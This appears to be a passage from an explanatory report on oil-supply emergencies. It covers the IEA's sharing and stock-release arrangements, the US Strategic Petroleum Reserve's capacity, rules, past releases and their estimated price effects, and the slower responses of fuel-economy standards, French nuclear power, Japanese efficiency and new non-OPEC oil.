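In May 1979 Sweden asked the other members for help under the single-member trigger. Its shortage exceeded 7 percent, but the governing board found too little support for activating the system and asked the Agency's staff to investigate. The staff attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, Swedish price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, and the shortage eased before the board had to decide.

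Sweden's price controls may have discouraged companies from selling there, so its partners had some reason to hesitate. But the treaty contained no exception for such shortages. In 1980 Lantzke, by then the Agency's executive director, interpreted the treaty more narrowly, writing that sharing was for politically or economically motivated export cuts, wars and major natural disasters, not for ordinary market fluctuations or strikes. A deliberate embargo would still qualify, but the Agency's staff now had to judge the cause of a shortage as well as its size.

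#### The Iran–Iraq War

Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980, and the market lost about 4 million barrels a day of their oil. This time members had large stocks, and they urged companies to use those stocks and avoid unusual purchases on the spot market. Spot prices still rose by about a third, to around $40 a barrel, but the worst was over by January 1981.

Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, whose 1982 study the IEA quotes at length, doubted that the appeals were decisive. They thought companies would probably have sold oil anyway, because business was slack and high interest rates made stocks expensive to hold. But they also thought governments had helped a good deal by encouraging sales, staying out of the bidding and showing they were ready to release compulsory stocks.

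### From sharing oil to releasing stocks

After 1979 the Agency wanted a way to respond to supply losses below 7 percent. In 1981 members agreed to consult promptly in any serious disruption, and in 1984 they adopted a procedure for coordinating stock releases and other measures. A release adds oil to the market immediately, and governments have paid for it before the crisis begins. Companies can sell the oil wherever there is demand, so nobody has to calculate supply rights or redirect cargoes.

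The new procedure gave members more flexibility, but it had the disadvantage that a coordinated release starts only when they decide to act. Formal sharing starts automatically unless members stop it, as the treaty's drafters had wanted after 1973.

The sharing rules are still in force. The IEA (2013) listed sharing available oil among the measures members must take in a major disruption, if necessary. But members had never activated the system by 1994, and they have not done so in any emergency action since. The IEA (2026) counted six collective actions up to March 2026. The latest came after the Strait of Hormuz closed, during what the Agency called the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Even then, members agreed to release 400 million barrels rather than activate the sharing system.

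### Would the agreement work in a serious shortage?

The agreement's slowness is its easiest weakness to demonstrate. Frightened buyers can raise prices within days, while formal sharing may take weeks to begin and weeks more to deliver oil. The 1979 crisis also showed that prices can double without the group losing the 7 percent of its oil supply that triggers sharing. The 1984 procedure largely answers this criticism, but it does not guarantee help to a member that has lost much more oil than the others.

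A harder problem is free riding, or benefiting from a common effort without contributing to it. Stock releases lower the world price for everyone, so if members use half the world's oil, roughly half the benefit goes to non-members. The formal sharing rules do not exclude non-members either, because members agree not to use an emergency to increase their share of world supply.

France was the obvious free rider until it joined in 1992, though it did have duties under the European Community's own sharing scheme. From 1980 the Agency had a way to combine its calculations with that scheme. China and India, now among the largest importers, cannot become full members because the treaty admits only OECD countries.

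Free riding within the group also became easier when members turned to stock releases. Under the sharing formula, a country with too little in storage runs short of oil, but in a coordinated release it benefits from the lower price even if it contributes very little.

Critics also doubt that governments would give up oil during a serious shortage. Britain and France would not in 1973, and Sweden's partners were reluctant in 1979. The IEA replies that a government that broke the agreement could lose its own protection in the next crisis. This gives a government good reason to share if it expects to need help later, but less reason if its voters are short of fuel now and it has plenty of domestic oil.

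Supporters argue that the agreement may discourage hoarding, since a government that expects help has less need to outbid its neighbours for oil. They also argue that it may deter embargoes, since an exporter gains little by singling out a country whose allies will replace the lost oil. If deterrence works, members would never need the sharing system, so its long disuse does not prove that it failed.

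The stock figures for 1979 and 1980 count against the claim that the agreement discouraged hoarding, although buyers might have stored even more without it. A better test would compare purchases by importers in France, which was outside the Agency, with purchases by importers in similar member countries. If French companies built up stocks much faster, after allowing for their different sources of oil, membership probably reduced hoarding somewhat. The large international companies supplied both groups, which complicates the comparison.

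CSIS noted in 2013 that exporters had not used the "oil weapon" again, apart from Iran's threats to close the Strait of Hormuz, but this does not show that the sharing agreement deterred them. Exporters had other reasons for restraint, since the 1973 embargo had won few political concessions and high prices had encouraged customers to use less oil. Records of Arab governments' discussions after 1974 would be more informative, especially if they showed that ministers had considered an embargo and rejected it because importers would share oil.

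The records of the board's debate on Sweden could show whether members questioned the facts of the case or simply did not want to give up oil. The Agency has tested its sharing procedures several times, but no country gives up fuel in these exercises. Stock releases are also a weak test, because a government can release stored oil without asking its own consumers to go short for another country.

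## The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and emergency oil releases

When members of the International Energy Agency release stocks together, the United States is expected to supply just over 40 percent of the oil. It draws this from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a federally owned store of crude oil on the Gulf of Mexico coast. Congress created the reserve in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975 to prevent a repeat of the disruption of 1973–74. In 1973 the CIA forecast a loss of 2.1 million barrels a day for the United States. Over five months, that would have come to about 315 million barrels, less than half of what the reserve held at its peak.

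### Salt caverns and the slow fill

The oil lies thousands of feet underground in 60 caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana, according to *Energy Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Engineers made the caverns by dissolving salt deposits with water. To release oil, operators pump river or lake water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil out through a well. To refill the cavern, they pump oil in and dispose of the salty water that comes out. Each release dissolves a little more salt, so the caverns grow and the salt between them gets thinner. The government designed the caverns it built for up to five complete drawdowns.

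Congress authorised a reserve of up to 1 billion barrels and set a first target of 500 million, about equal to US imports over the three consecutive months when they were highest. Filling began in 1977 and went slowly. The reserve held about 300 million barrels in January 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve hits lowest level since January 1983* (2026). That implies an average fill rate of about 160,000 barrels a day. In the early 1980s Congress called for at least 300,000 a day, or as much as the available money would buy. The reserve passed 500 million barrels later in the decade and peaked at almost 727 million in 2010.

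A government that fills a reserve competes with other buyers and pushes up the price. *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (Kilian and Zhou 2019) estimates that the original fill raised the price of oil by as much as 29 percent, or about $4 a barrel. By August 1990 the effect had shrunk to 9 percent, about $1.

### When the government may release oil

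The 1975 act allowed a release only if the president found a "severe energy supply interruption" or if the international energy programme required one. Its drafters meant the reserve for physical shortages and deliberately left price out of the test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve*. But once federal price controls ended, a shortage showed up mainly as higher prices rather than queues.

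Congress added a price test in 1992. Under the U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), a severe interruption also exists if the president determines that an emergency has significantly reduced supply, that prices have risen severely as a result, and that the increase is likely to do major harm to the economy. The law sets no numerical thresholds for these conditions, so the president has a good deal of discretion.

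For a lesser shortage, the government may sell up to 30 million barrels over at most 60 days if at least 252.4 million remain in the reserve. This minimum was 500 million until 2016, but Congress lowered it four times in five years. The energy department may also sell up to 5 million barrels to test its procedures, or lend oil to companies, which return it with extra barrels as interest. In 2026 it lent 172 million barrels and expected about 200 million back by 2028, according to *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026). Congress can also order sales just to raise money, and by 2026 such sales had removed nearly 170 million barrels.

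In an emergency sale the department auctions the oil to the highest bidders, who may export it. The trade publication Hart Energy reported that buyers sent more than 5 million barrels of emergency oil to Europe and Asia in June 2022, and said the exports were weakening the effect on American fuel prices. But crude oil is nearly fungible, so a barrel sold in Europe reduces Europe's need for other oil and lowers the world price about as much as a barrel refined in Texas.

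### Volume and release rate

Governments often describe a reserve by the number of days of imports it could replace. In 2012 the American reserve held 696 million barrels and the country's net imports were 8.72 million a day, so the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2012) gave it 80 days of "import protection". But the reserve is designed to release at most 4.4 million barrels a day, so it could have replaced at most about half of net imports, for 158 days.

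Three formulas show how volume and rate work together:

oil released per day = the daily loss or the maximum release rate, whichever is smaller

days of cover = usable oil ÷ oil released per day

remaining gap = daily loss − oil released per day

The table applies them to a reserve with 400 million usable barrels. It compares the design rate with 2.7 million barrels a day, the rate the energy department thought it could achieve in December 2025. Quantities are in millions of barrels a day, except in the last column.

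| Daily loss | Maximum release rate | Oil released | Remaining gap | Days until empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 91 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 200 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 148 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 148 |

If the country loses 4 million barrels a day, the reserve lasts longer at the lower rate, but only because it leaves a third of the loss uncovered. Doubling the reserve to 800 million barrels would make it last 296 days but would not reduce the daily shortfall. To reduce the shortfall, the government would need more working pumps, wells and pipelines.

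The example is slightly optimistic because the reserve may take 13 days to start releasing oil, and a loss of 4 million barrels a day adds up to 52 million barrels in that time. The release rate also falls when the caverns run low.

#### Maintenance problems

In December 2025 the Big Hill site in Texas held about 90 million barrels but could release none because of construction work. At Bryan Mound, also in Texas, the pumps could deliver 1.5 million barrels a day, but the pipelines and terminals outside could take only about 1 million because they were already handling domestic oil. With such limits at each site, the whole reserve could have delivered about 2.2 million barrels a day, half its design rate. The pipelines would probably have more room in a real shortage.

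The construction at Big Hill is part of a $1.4 billion refurbishment that the energy department approved in 2015. The department expected to finish by 2024, but now expects the work to continue into 2028. To stay within budget, it dropped the West Hackberry site in Louisiana from the project. Most caverns there have only one well, so if a well broke, the oil in its cavern would be out of reach until engineers drilled another. In May 2024 a well at Bryan Mound ruptured without warning, and the reserve lost as much as 400,000 barrels.

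GAO puts the backlog of major repairs at about $230 million, and officials told its auditors they were holding the equipment together with "Band-Aids". The department spent an average of $11 million a year on major repairs from 2014 to 2025, not counting the refurbishment. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years, even if nothing else broke.

### The case for public stocks

Oil companies also store oil, but they have reason to store less than the country needs. Suppose it costs $5 to store a barrel for a year, and there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis that raises its price by $60. The company can expect to gain only $3, so it does not store the barrel. But if selling that barrel in a crisis would save the rest of the country another $60, through cheaper imports and fewer lost jobs, the total expected benefit is $6 and the barrel is worth storing.

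Companies may also doubt that a government would let them keep the $60. A company that expects to be made to share its oil at controlled prices, as American refiners were in 1974, has even less reason to store it.

Public stocks can displace private ones, because companies expect to earn less from storing oil if they think the government will hold prices down in a crisis. If companies store 3 fewer barrels for every 10 the government adds, total stocks rise by only 7. During a release, companies can do the reverse by buying government oil and putting it in their own tanks. Kilian and Zhou found that private stocks offset part of a release at first but tended to fall later. Their estimates are imprecise and cover releases rather than the reserve's build-up, so they do not show how much private storage the reserve has displaced. GAO's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2018) reports that the energy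 department did not fully consider private stocks when it last reviewed the reserve's size.

#### Industry obligations in Europe and Japan

Most European countries rely on privately held stocks to meet their international commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2019). Some, including Germany, have an agency that holds oil and charges the cost to oil companies. Japan has a government reserve but also requires refiners and importers to keep stocks. When the obligation falls on industry, fuel buyers rather than taxpayers ultimately pay for most of the storage.

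Companies can hold part of their obligation as petrol or diesel, close to the people who will use it. The American reserve holds crude, which is of little use when refineries can't run. But a company needs some oil just to operate. If it would normally hold 40 days' supply and the law requires 70, the obligation adds only 30 days to the country's protection. Governments also have less control over a release. They can lower the obligation, but a company that expects prices to keep rising may hold on to its oil.

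#### When to release oil

A government that releases oil early may stop a panic before buyers start hoarding, but if the disruption gets worse, it will have less left when oil is most valuable. Suppose oil costs $100 today and will cost either $160 or $70 in three months. If the two prices are equally likely, the expected price is $115 and the government should wait. If the chance of $160 is only one in four, the expected price is $92.50 and it should sell now. This calculation leaves out the effect of the sale itself, which could make the higher price less likely by preventing hoarding.

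The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States should use the reserve rarely and only for major disruptions. It thinks constant attempts to smooth the price would weaken the incentive for people to use less oil and for companies to produce more. Politicians would also be tempted to sell oil whenever voters complained about petrol prices. These are good reasons not to respond to every price increase, but they do not show that a government should wait once a major disruption has begun.

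#### Deterring an embargo

In its 1977 plan for the reserve, the government claimed that stocks would give "credible evidence" that the United States was willing to protect its economy, and would relieve pressure on its foreign policy. Stocks could also make an embargo less profitable. A large release in 1973 would have limited the price increase that enriched the Arab producers, and might have left them with a loss.

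But exporters can see how much oil the reserve holds and may decide to wait until it runs out. There has been no similar embargo since 1974, but that is weak evidence that stocks deter embargoes, as it is weak evidence that the sharing agreement does.

### The releases of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022

The United States joined other IEA members in four coordinated oil releases before 2026. The price effects in the table come from Kilian and Zhou, whose data end in 2018.

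| Year | Reason | American oil released (million barrels) | Estimated effect on the price of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | War over Kuwait | 17.3 | −6%, just under $2 |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 11.0 | −6%, about $3 |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 30.6 | −11%, about $12 |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180.0 | Not covered |

Critics of the 1991 release argued that it came too late to matter and that Allied military success and extra OPEC output had brought the price down.

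Hurricane Katrina closed refineries along the Gulf Coast, which reduced demand for crude more than supply. The energy department offered 30 million barrels from the reserve, but companies bought only 11 million because they needed petrol and diesel, which the reserve didn't have.

The 2022 release was much larger, averaging about 1 million barrels a day for six months and taking 31 percent of the oil in the reserve. Although the oil was flowing at less than a quarter of the design rate, workers had to make repeated emergency repairs to leaking pipes and pumps. President Biden made the legal finding of a severe supply interruption, but the larger of the year's two emergency sales was also part of a plan to address high fuel prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Oil Releases*.

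### How much the releases lowered prices

#### Kilian and Zhou's estimates

Governments tend to release oil when its price is rising, so a simple comparison would make releases look ineffective or even harmful. To address this, Kilian and Zhou used a vector autoregression, the method Bernanke and colleagues had used for monetary policy. Their monthly data, from October 1977 to October 2018, covered world oil production, economic activity, oil stocks, the price of oil and changes in the reserve. The oil market and the economy could not explain about 55 percent of the variation in those changes, and Kilian and Zhou attributed that share to independent policy decisions. They then added up the effects of the decisions made during each episode.

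They conclude that releases have helped stabilise the oil price, but only modestly. Independent changes in the reserve explained about 8 percent of the variation in the price over the whole period.

They consider the 2011 release much more successful than the earlier ones, but its larger effect on the price in dollars comes mostly from its size and the higher price of oil that year. For each 10 million barrels released, the price fell by about 3.5 percent in 1991, 5.5 percent in 2005 and 3.6 percent in 2011. Other IEA members released oil at the same time, so these figures may include some of the effect of their releases.

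Unlike buyers, companies that borrow oil from the reserve must return it. Kilian and Zhou studied a loan of crude that began in September 2000 because of a shortage of heating oil. The loan lowered the price by up to 14 percent, or $4 a barrel, but by mid-2004 the price was about $2 higher than it would otherwise have been because of the returns.

They assumed in their model that a release lowers the price after some months, so they could estimate the size of the effect but not test whether it existed. Even with that assumption, they could not rule out that the effect of a single, typical release was close to zero. But the government announced the 2011 release before the oil reached the market, so if prices fell on the announcement, the model may have missed part of the effect.

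#### The Treasury's estimate for 2022

Two Treasury officials, Harris and Wolfram (2022), estimated in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* that the joint release lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. They counted 1 million barrels a day from the United States and 0.33 million from its partners, then divided the increase in supply by the price elasticity of demand, using −0.08 and −0.20 as plausible values.

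They do not show the whole calculation, but a world supply of 100 million barrels a day and a crude price of $105 reproduce their results.

| Step | Elasticity −0.20 | Elasticity −0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in world supply | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| Fall in the price of crude | 6.7% | 16.6% |
| Fall per barrel | $7.00 | $17.50 |
| Fall per gallon (42 gallons to a barrel) | 17 cents | 42 cents |

Harris and Wolfram also applied an earlier model by Richard Newell and Brian Prest, which relates prices to the total oil in storage rather than the daily flow. It produced an estimate of 38 cents a gallon, although Newell and Prest had designed it for much smaller releases.

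All these figures are predictions from assumed relationships, and the officials worked for the administration that had ordered the release. They assumed that producers did not cut output in response and that filling stations passed on the whole saving. Refineries were so busy in 2022 that they may have kept some of that saving. Harris and Wolfram also left out a 17-million-barrel rise in private American stocks between March and July, which they considered a minor factor. According to Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?*, many other analysts expected a reduction of about 15 cents, close to the bottom of the Treasury's range.

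#### What a release could do in a larger crisis

A release can lower prices much more when the shortage is severe and demand hardly responds to price. If importers had released 2.7 million barrels a day in 1973, the world's supply loss would have fallen from about 4 million barrels a day to 1.3 million. With an elasticity of −0.05, the price increase implied by the exact formula would have fallen from 327 percent to about 59 percent.

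That calculation assumes the producers would not have cut output further in response. Kilian and Zhou found little change in world production after American releases, but none of those releases responded to a deliberate embargo.

### The missing target size

The reserve's ideal size depends on how likely a disruption is, how much damage the stored oil would prevent and how much the reserve costs to maintain. GAO warned in 1979 that these were extremely difficult to estimate. In its 2016 review, the energy department examined a range of sizes without choosing one. In 2018, GAO asked Congress to set a target, but Congress had not done so by May 2026.

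The reserve's purpose has changed. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, so the IEA's 90-day rule no longer sets a minimum for it. The country is now less likely to run short of oil than to suffer from a rise in the world price, so its imports are a poor guide to how much it should store. The maximum release rate of 4.4 million barrels a day dates from 1996, when the country still relied heavily on foreign oil.

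In 2025 the new administration said it wanted to fill the reserve to its practical capacity of about 680 million barrels. The Department of Energy estimated that the 250 million barrels then needed would cost about $20 billion at $80 a barrel. Congress provided $171 million, enough for about 2 million barrels. As of May 2026, the law still required the department to sell another 92.6 million barrels by 2031.

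## Cutting oil use and finding other suppliers

Emergency stocks help only for a limited time, so a country that fears a long cut-off also has to use less oil or buy it from someone else. After 1973 importers did both. They replaced cars, power stations and factories that burned a lot of oil, and companies developed new oilfields outside OPEC. These changes eventually brought the price down, but most took at least four years to make much difference.

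### Why oil use fell slowly

Because people replace cars and furnaces slowly, a price rise takes years to have its full effect. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, estimated how long six industrial countries took to adjust, using data from 1950 to 1982. For four of them, including France, he used this equation:

log(oil use) = constant + a × log(income) + b × log(price) + k × log(previous year's oil use)

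The coefficient b is the price elasticity of demand in the first year. Each year's oil use depends partly on the year before, so the effect of a price rise builds up. After n years the elasticity is:

b × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1))

Gately estimated b at −0.18 and k at 0.75 for France. With those values, a lasting 10 percent rise in the price of crude would have reduced French oil use by roughly these amounts.

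| Time since the price rise | Reduction in oil use |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8% |
| 2 years | 3.2% |
| 5 years | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 6.8% |
| Eventually | 7.2% |

The United States responded less, with an elasticity of −0.05 in the first year and −0.37 in the long run. Japan's was −0.07 at first and −1.09 in the long run. Given the actual prices and incomes, the equations would have predicted the six countries' combined oil use in 1985 almost exactly. This was partly luck, because a large underestimate for Japan offset overestimates for other countries.

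By 1985 oil use was 30 percent below its 1973 level in Britain, 20 to 25 percent below in France, West Germany and Italy, 14 percent below in Japan and 10 percent below in the United States. The embargo was not the only cause. World demand kept growing slowly until 1978 and fell only after the second big price rise, in 1979 and 1980.

### American cars

The 1975 act that created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve also set Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards for new cars. Each manufacturer's cars had to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. A company could still sell large cars if it sold enough economical ones to meet the average.

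New cars averaged 15.8 miles per gallon in 1975 and about 27 in 1985. Over 10,000 miles, that cut fuel use from 633 gallons to 370, or 41 percent. These are test results, and drivers on real roads got about 15 percent fewer miles per gallon. The savings came slowly because a car built in 1980 had an expected life of 12 years.

Greene reports in *Why CAFE Worked* that Americans drove 80 percent more in 1995 than in 1975 but used only 20 percent more fuel. He estimates that better fuel economy was by then saving about 45 billion gallons a year. That is 2.9 million barrels a day, nearly three-quarters of the world's net loss of oil in 1973. His figure allows for the rebound effect, the extra driving people do when each mile costs less, which he puts at 10 to 20 percent of the potential saving.

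The saving is relative to what Americans would otherwise have burned. They used almost as much transport fuel in 1985 as in 1978, the peak year. Gately found that most of the fall in American oil use up to 1985 came from heavy fuel oil, which power stations burned.

#### Standards or fuel prices

Petrol prices were rising as the standards came into force, so economists disagree about which of the two made cars more fuel-efficient. Robert Crandall and colleagues argued in 1986 that fuel prices alone would have produced nearly all of the improvement up to 1983. They thought the standards could not have had much effect on car design before the 1979 or 1980 models. By 1979 American-made cars were already 670 pounds lighter than in 1975.

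Greene (1990), in *CAFE or Price?*, reached the opposite conclusion using manufacturers' average fuel economy for 1978 to 1989. He assumed that a company's costs rise as its average moves away from either the legal standard or what buyers want at current fuel prices. He estimated that the standards influenced the cars companies built perhaps twice as much as petrol prices did, and he found no sign that the standards' effect was weaker before 1983.

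The size of the improvement supports him. For manufacturers that the standards did not constrain, Greene found that the long-run elasticity of fuel economy with respect to the fuel price was about 0.2. At that elasticity, the price of petrol would have had to rise about 15-fold to raise the average from 15.8 to 27 miles per gallon. Some early studies put the elasticity nearer 0.5, but the price would still have had to triple, and it did not rise that much after adjusting for inflation.

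Light-truck owners paid the same fuel prices as car owners, but the fuel-economy standards for trucks were weaker. Between 1975 and 1983 the average American-made car lost 1,070 pounds, while the average light truck lost only 250. Truck buyers may have been less willing to accept a smaller vehicle. But new cars still averaged 28.5 miles per gallon in 1996, ten years after the oil price collapsed, which is hard to explain by prices alone.

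The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, points out that the government has raised fuel economy standards only when petrol prices were rising, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the standards from those of prices. Prices probably caused much of the early reduction in car weight, while the standards raised fuel economy further and kept it from falling back.

Greene also explains why a fuel-economy standard might achieve more than a higher fuel price. He calculates that choosing a small car that did 40 miles per gallon over one that did 30 would change the buyer's total costs by only about $100, because the more economical car's higher price would offset most of the fuel saving. A manufacturer would take a large risk by redesigning all its models for such a small advantage, but under a common standard its competitors have to take the same risk.

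#### Side effects

The weaker rules for light trucks did more to limit fuel savings once families began to buy minivans and sport-utility vehicles. Trucks' share of new vehicles rose from 19 percent in 1975 to 41 percent in 1996. Without that shift, new cars and trucks together would have averaged 26.5 miles per gallon in 1996 instead of 24.6. Greene thinks the standards had little to do with the shift, since trucks' share had been rising for decades, but he acknowledges that he cannot settle the question.

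Critics also blamed lighter cars for road deaths. In 1997 the federal road safety agency estimated that making every car 100 pounds lighter, and correspondingly smaller, would increase deaths by 1.1 percent. But the death rate kept falling after 1975. Greene suggests this was partly because the heaviest cars had almost disappeared, so colliding cars were closer in weight.

### French nuclear power

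In 1973 France imported 77.5 percent of its primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or other forms), Vendryes notes in *Observations from France*. Oil supplied 69 percent of primary energy, according to the French energy ministry's answer to a parliamentary question (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 65601*). Oil also generated 39 percent of the country's electricity.

In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order about 13 gigawatts of nuclear capacity within two years, or roughly 14 reactors of the type it was then building. The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), had already ordered six reactors between 1970 and 1973. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) writes that French officials and engineers had agreed on a massive expansion before the crisis. The oil shock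 gave them the political support and money to build much faster.

#### Pace and cost

France eventually built 58 reactors of this kind and connected about 50 gigawatts to the grid between 1980 and 1990. The table uses the estimates from Grubler (2012), *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*.

| Reactor size (megawatts) | Number built | Construction period | Average construction time (months) | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
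|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, first series | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4,900 |
| 900, later series | 28 | 1974–87 | 65–67 | 5,500–6,500 |
| 1,300, first series | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6,900 |
| 1,300, second series | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8,400 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

EDF's reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors. EDF ordered reactors in batches and at first built one proven American design under licence. It also managed construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers. Public opposition had little influence on the government's decisions.

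Construction became slower and more expensive as the French moved to larger reactors and replaced American components with their own designs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, which uses later figures from the state auditor, finds that earlier studies overestimated the rise in costs and that builders learned from experience within each type of reactor. But it confirms that the reactors built at the end of the expansion were more expensive.

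Grubler puts the cost of the whole civilian programme up to 2000 at about 1.6 trillion francs in 1998 money, or $330 billion in 2008 dollars. Of this, 480 billion francs went on building the reactors, including interest. The rest went mainly on fuel, operations, research and provision for waste.

France also built more than it needed. In 1973 official planners expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used only 300. EDF's debt reached about 230 billion francs by the end of the 1980s. Super-Phénix, an experimental type of reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used, failed and cost about 65 billion francs over its lifetime.

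#### The effect on oil

Reactors from the 1974 order began supplying electricity between 1979 and 1981. By 1985 nuclear power produced 65 percent of French electricity, according to EDF's *Nuclear and fossil generation 1985* (1986). Hawk and Schipper's *The Role of Oil in Electricity Generation in Five European Countries* (1989) found that by 1986 oil generated no more than 5.6 percent of the electricity in France, West Germany, Sweden, or England and Wales.

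But power stations had burned only about 11 percent of France's oil in 1973. Even if they had stopped burning oil completely, that would explain only about half of the 20 to 25 percent fall in French oil use. Homes and factories also switched from oil to electricity, which the new reactors could supply. By 1985 oil's share of France's primary energy had fallen to 43.5 percent.

West Germany responded faster because it had power stations that could burn gas. Its oil-fired generation fell to less than a quarter of the 1973 level by 1975, but returned to the 1973 level in 1976. Lasting reductions came when coal and nuclear power replaced oil. In Italy, the fifth country in Hawk and Schipper's study, oil still generated 39 percent of electricity in 1986. Italy had few fuels of its own, and its oil refiners and later the public opposed nuclear power.

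The old oil-fired power stations remained in reserve. Hawk and Schipper calculated that running them as hard as possible would add nearly 2 million barrels a day to the five countries' oil demand. The stations could replace other sources of electricity in an emergency, but they also made it easy to go back to oil.

### Japan's efficiency and its dependence on the Gulf

Before the first oil shock, oil supplied more than 77 percent of Japan's energy, according to MEED's *In search of security*. Japan imported nearly all of it, and 77.5 percent of its crude came from the Middle East.

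Japanese manufacturers had strong reasons to save energy. Steelmakers adopted continuous casting, which shapes molten steel directly and avoids reheating cold ingots. Cement makers switched from oil to coal. A 1979 law made large factories appoint energy managers. But Japan also closed most of its aluminium smelters, which had depended on electricity from oil, and imported the metal instead. Part of the fall in the country's oil use therefore came from moving energy-intensive production abroad.

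In 2002 Japan used less primary energy per dollar of output than any other country, according to the ECCJ, Japan's energy conservation centre. The centre, whose job is to promote conservation, credits conservation measures for this. The comparison also depends on exchange rates and on what each country produces.

Japan's power companies built nuclear, coal and gas-fired stations. Japan, like France, had nuclear power before the embargo. Two reactors of the type it later relied on entered service in 1970, according to the industry association JAIF. By about 2003 oil's share of energy supply had fallen to 50 percent, while coal supplied 18 percent and gas and nuclear power 13 percent each. Three-quarters of Japan's liquefied natural gas came from the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Japanese Energy Profile*, so the move to gas also brought in new suppliers.

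Japan had less success in finding new oil suppliers. It bought more from China and Indonesia, and by 1987 the Middle East's share of its oil imports had fallen to 68 percent. Asian producers then needed more of their own oil, and by 2003 the share had risen to 88.5 percent. The IEA's *Japan Oil Security Policy* puts the share at 80 to 90 percent.

Japan still became less dependent on Middle Eastern oil, which supplied about 60 percent of its energy in 1973 (77 percent × 77.5 percent) and about 44 percent in 2003 (50 percent × 88.5 percent). But most of the replacement fuels were imported too. *Historical perspectives on Japanese energy policies* reports that Japan's overall dependence on imported energy fell only from 88 percent in 1975 to 83 percent in 1985.

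### Oil from Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico

High prices made it worthwhile to produce oil in places where it cost far more than in the Gulf. As an illustration, an offshore field might cost $6 a barrel to develop and $2 a barrel to run. No company would develop the field if it expected to sell the oil for $3 a barrel, but at $11 it would make a profit of $3 a barrel. If the price fell to $5 after the field was built, the company would lose money on its investment but keep pumping, because the price would still exceed the $2 running cost.

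The price of oil, adjusted for inflation, fell by nearly 40 percent from 1981 to 1985, but output outside OPEC still grew by 15 percent between 1980 and 1985, partly because companies had already spent the money on exploration and platforms.

The largest early gains came from oil found before the embargo. Companies discovered the main Alaskan and North Sea fields in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The British government already expected North Sea oil from 1975, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. Environmental lawsuits were holding up the Alaskan pipeline, but in November 1973, a month after the embargo began, Congress passed a law to let construction go ahead. Oil started to flow in 1977.

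Alaskan oil stopped the decline in American production but did not return it to its earlier peak. Gately calculated that output in 1985 was 7 percent below the 1970 level and would have been 25 percent below it without Alaskan oil. The difference is roughly 1.7 million barrels a day.

Mexico's new oil owed more to exploration after the shock. Gately describes Mexico's discoveries as the only substantial ones outside OPEC since 1973, and by 1986 the country held about a tenth of the world's reserves. Among smaller producers, Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman together doubled their output between 1979 and 1985, to 3 million barrels a day. The embargo therefore sped up some projects and made others profitable, but much of the new oil of the 1970s would have come anyway.

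### How long each response took

The dates below mark roughly when each response began to have a large effect.

| Response | Started before October 1973? | First large effect | Years after the embargo began |
|---|---|---|---|
| West German power stations switch to gas | Partly | 1975 | 2 |
| Alaskan oil | Yes | 1977 | 4 |
| North Sea oil | Yes | About 1977 | 4 |
| Mexican oil | Mostly no | Late 1970s | 4–6 |
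| American standards, new cars | No | 1978–80 | 5–7 |
| French reactors | Partly | 1979–81 | 6–8 |
| Japanese efficiency and other fuels | Partly | Early 1980s | 7 or more |
| American standards, most cars on the road | No | Mid-1980s or later | 10 or more |

A government that had started from nothing in October 1973 would have waited longer than some of these figures suggest. The Alaskan pipeline took only four years because companies had already found the oil and designed the route. France could order reactors in bulk because it had already chosen a design and begun building it.

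### The price collapse of 1986

By the mid-1980s the United States was producing much more economic output per barrel of oil, and OPEC had lost much of its market. The figures below are approximate, and prices are yearly averages for oil imported into the United States.

| Year | American oil use per unit of economic output (1973 = 100) | OPEC's share of world oil production | Price per barrel in 1985 dollars |
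|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 100 | Just over 50% | $9 |
| 1979 | 90 | Just under 50% | $31 |
| 1985 | 67 | Just under 30% | $27 |
| 1986 | 67 | Just over 30% | $14 |

Other producers generally sold all the oil they could, while OPEC adjusted its output to hold up the price. The amount it could sell was therefore:

demand for OPEC oil = world demand − production outside OPEC

Between 1980 and 1985, world demand for oil fell by 5 to 7 million barrels a day. Because production elsewhere also rose, demand for OPEC's oil fell by more, about 12 million barrels a day. The 1980–82 recession and the end of American price controls both contributed.

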